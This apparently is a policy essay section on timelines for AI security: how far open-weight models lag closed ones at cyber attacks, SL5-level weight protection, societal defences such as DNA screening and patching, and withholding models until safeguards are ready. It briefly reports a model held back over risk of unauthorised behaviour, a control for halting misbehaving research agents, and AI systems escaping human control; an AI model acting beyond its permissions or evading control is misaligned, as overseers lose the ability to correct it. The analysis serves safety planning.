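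In July 2026, AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind leading closed models at cyber attacks. It tested models on 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and on longer attacks on simulated company networks. One of these attacks takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours of an expert's time. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well as a leading closed model released four months earlier. On the network attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. For models from most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

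Four to seven months is a reasonable planning range, but not a dependable one. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But its estimate did not cover the big jump in cyber ability that came with Mythos Preview in April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between August and November. Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Open-weight developers may need longer to catch up after a sudden advance.

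If the first dangerous model came out on 31 March 2028 and the lag were four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would come out between the end of July and the end of October. Both estimates of the lag compare release dates, so a company might delay the spread by keeping its model private for a while. Theft could eliminate the lag, because a thief can publish the weights the same day.

Even if SL5 takes three years and the ability it was meant to protect will be public within seven months, the developer would still have a use for the site, because SL5 would protect whichever model is newest. The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that keeping one fixed ability out of everyone's hands gets harder each year, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. People can often run on a laptop what needed a world-class computing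 centre only a couple of years earlier. Rules aimed at the newest models don't have this problem, because only a few organisations can build such models at any time.

### Using the interval to build defences

Toner calls the time before a dangerous ability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to strengthen society's defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim of this work as reducing the harm expected once an ability has spread to a given extent. It argues that this matters more as the number of developers grows, because controlling each of them becomes less practical.

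Toner's buffer begins when people can clearly foresee the ability, which may be well before anyone has built the model:

time for defences = warning before the first model + lag until spread

If tests give 12 months of warning and the lag is four to seven months, society has 16 to 19 months to prepare. A law could take effect in that time at Illinois's pace, but not on the EU's timetable. Toner supports both better forecasts, which lengthen the warning, and limited restrictions on release, which lengthen the lag.

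DNA-synthesis screening is one of her examples. Companies that make DNA to order for laboratories can check each order for dangerous sequences before they make it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists checks on who the customer is. Screening works whichever AI model the customer used, so it still helps after open-weight models have caught up. But an attacker will look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so the lead time ends only when nearly every supplier screens. Getting reluctant companies to take part is probably the slow part. If that required a law with a 23-month wait like Illinois's, 16 to 19 months would be too short, and legislators would have to start before the warning.

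In software patching, the bottleneck is instead writing each correction, releasing it and installing it on every affected computer. AI can evidently find flaws fast enough. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and its partners had used Mythos Preview to identify more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*. The correction to the compression tool Brotli still hadn't reached users after more than six months, which is longer than Epoch AI's four-month lag. Mozilla can update its own browser quickly, but a hospital may have to test an update before installing it on its equipment.

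Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, would put most of the effort into such defences. Their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues that restricting what AI companies release can gain only a few months and also keeps it from legitimate users. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. It later withdrew most of those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather pay for security testing at schools, hospitals and power companies, and for better screening of DNA orders.

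Their objection is a good reason not to rely on restrictions alone, but it isn't a reason to wait. They admit that defences require legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US federal government is bad at all three. By their own account, defences are slow to put in place, so work on them has to start early. A few months of restricted access could also help if defenders use them to patch vulnerabilities.

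Toner acknowledges that her examples are sketches and that she isn't a specialist in either field. She says the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast and several dangers arrive at once. She also doubts that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, so it can't replace monitoring and security at AI developers.

### Starting only the long-lead items

A developer that has missed the start date for SL5 can still shorten the delay by reordering its work. RAND generally advises finishing one security level before spending on the next, because costs rise steeply. But if a developer has to reach several levels within a few years, RAND advises starting the higher-level measures that can't be completed quickly "in parallel" with the lower-level ones.

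Using the lead times in the calendar, a developer that started 12 months of work against criminals in January 2027, then did 36 months of SL5 work, would finish in January 2031. If it ran the two programmes in parallel, it would finish a year earlier, in January 2030. It could not finish sooner than that, because the SL5 work alone takes 36 months.

The steps to start now are those with long waits: choosing a site, ordering transformers, asking a chip manufacturer for security features, and designing the system of staff checks. None of them disrupts researchers' work yet. Research can also take a long time, and Anthropic has started on it. It reported on 2 April 2026 that it had launched the ambitious research projects planned in its safety roadmap, less than six weeks after that version of its policy took effect.

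To meet the March 2028 deadline, a developer would begin these items in January 2027 and RAND's urgent work by the end of March 2027. It could start the classifier as late as June, or December if it already had a team and a tested method. Governments would begin with whatever needs a new statute, and hire testers while the legislature considers the bill.

The one serious risk of starting in parallel is that a developer short of security engineers could end up late at both levels. A half-built shielded site protects nothing, and even a finished one protects little if the staff still have weak passwords. A developer that has to choose should put the work against criminals first, because there are many more criminals than top states and the work will be useful sooner.

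### Withholding a model until its safeguards are ready

The other way to deal with a late safeguard is to delay the public release that requires it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to its defensive partners in April 2026 because the model's abilities had increased so much. Axios reported that the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. A public version followed in June, and defenders found thousands of flaws in the meantime. Anthropic says it had been developing safeguards for such models since April, so those in the public version took about ten weeks at most.

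A developer can sometimes deal with a missing safeguard by improving the model instead. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI never released that version. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after holding back GPT-6.1 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

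Both delays lasted weeks, which is enough time for filters and retraining. Withholding a model from customers does much less for security, because a thief can steal the weights whether or not anyone can buy access. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays reports that OpenAI and Anthropic may never release some of their newest models, and Anthropic said that keeping a system inside the company doesn't eliminate the risks. OpenAI's staff can also give internally used models access to the internet and the company's code. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes a new OpenAI control that can stop the output of research systems within 35 seconds of an order. That would help against a misbehaving agent, but it can't recover stolen weights.

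A developer can postpone the date by which it needs security only by delaying training. Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks for this kind of reason. If a developer needed an SL5 site by March 2028 and began work on it in January 2027, the site would be 21 months late, and waiting for it would require a delay about 15 times as long as Anthropic's.

Few companies could sustain a 21-month wait alone. Anthropic has described its delays as costly, and since November it has had to answer to shareholders. If it waited 21 months while others continued, rivals would pass it, and open-weight developers probably would too. Its restraint would then protect people from its own model but not from equally capable ones. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and now states only that it remains free to do so.

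Withholding is therefore a good fallback for safeguards that take weeks or months, and developers have shown they will use it. For SL5, it would work only if the main developers waited together. They could agree to wait, but any of them could leave the agreement. A law could require them to wait, but if it moved at the AI Act's pace, a law proposed in January 2027 would enter into force three months after the SL5 site was ready.
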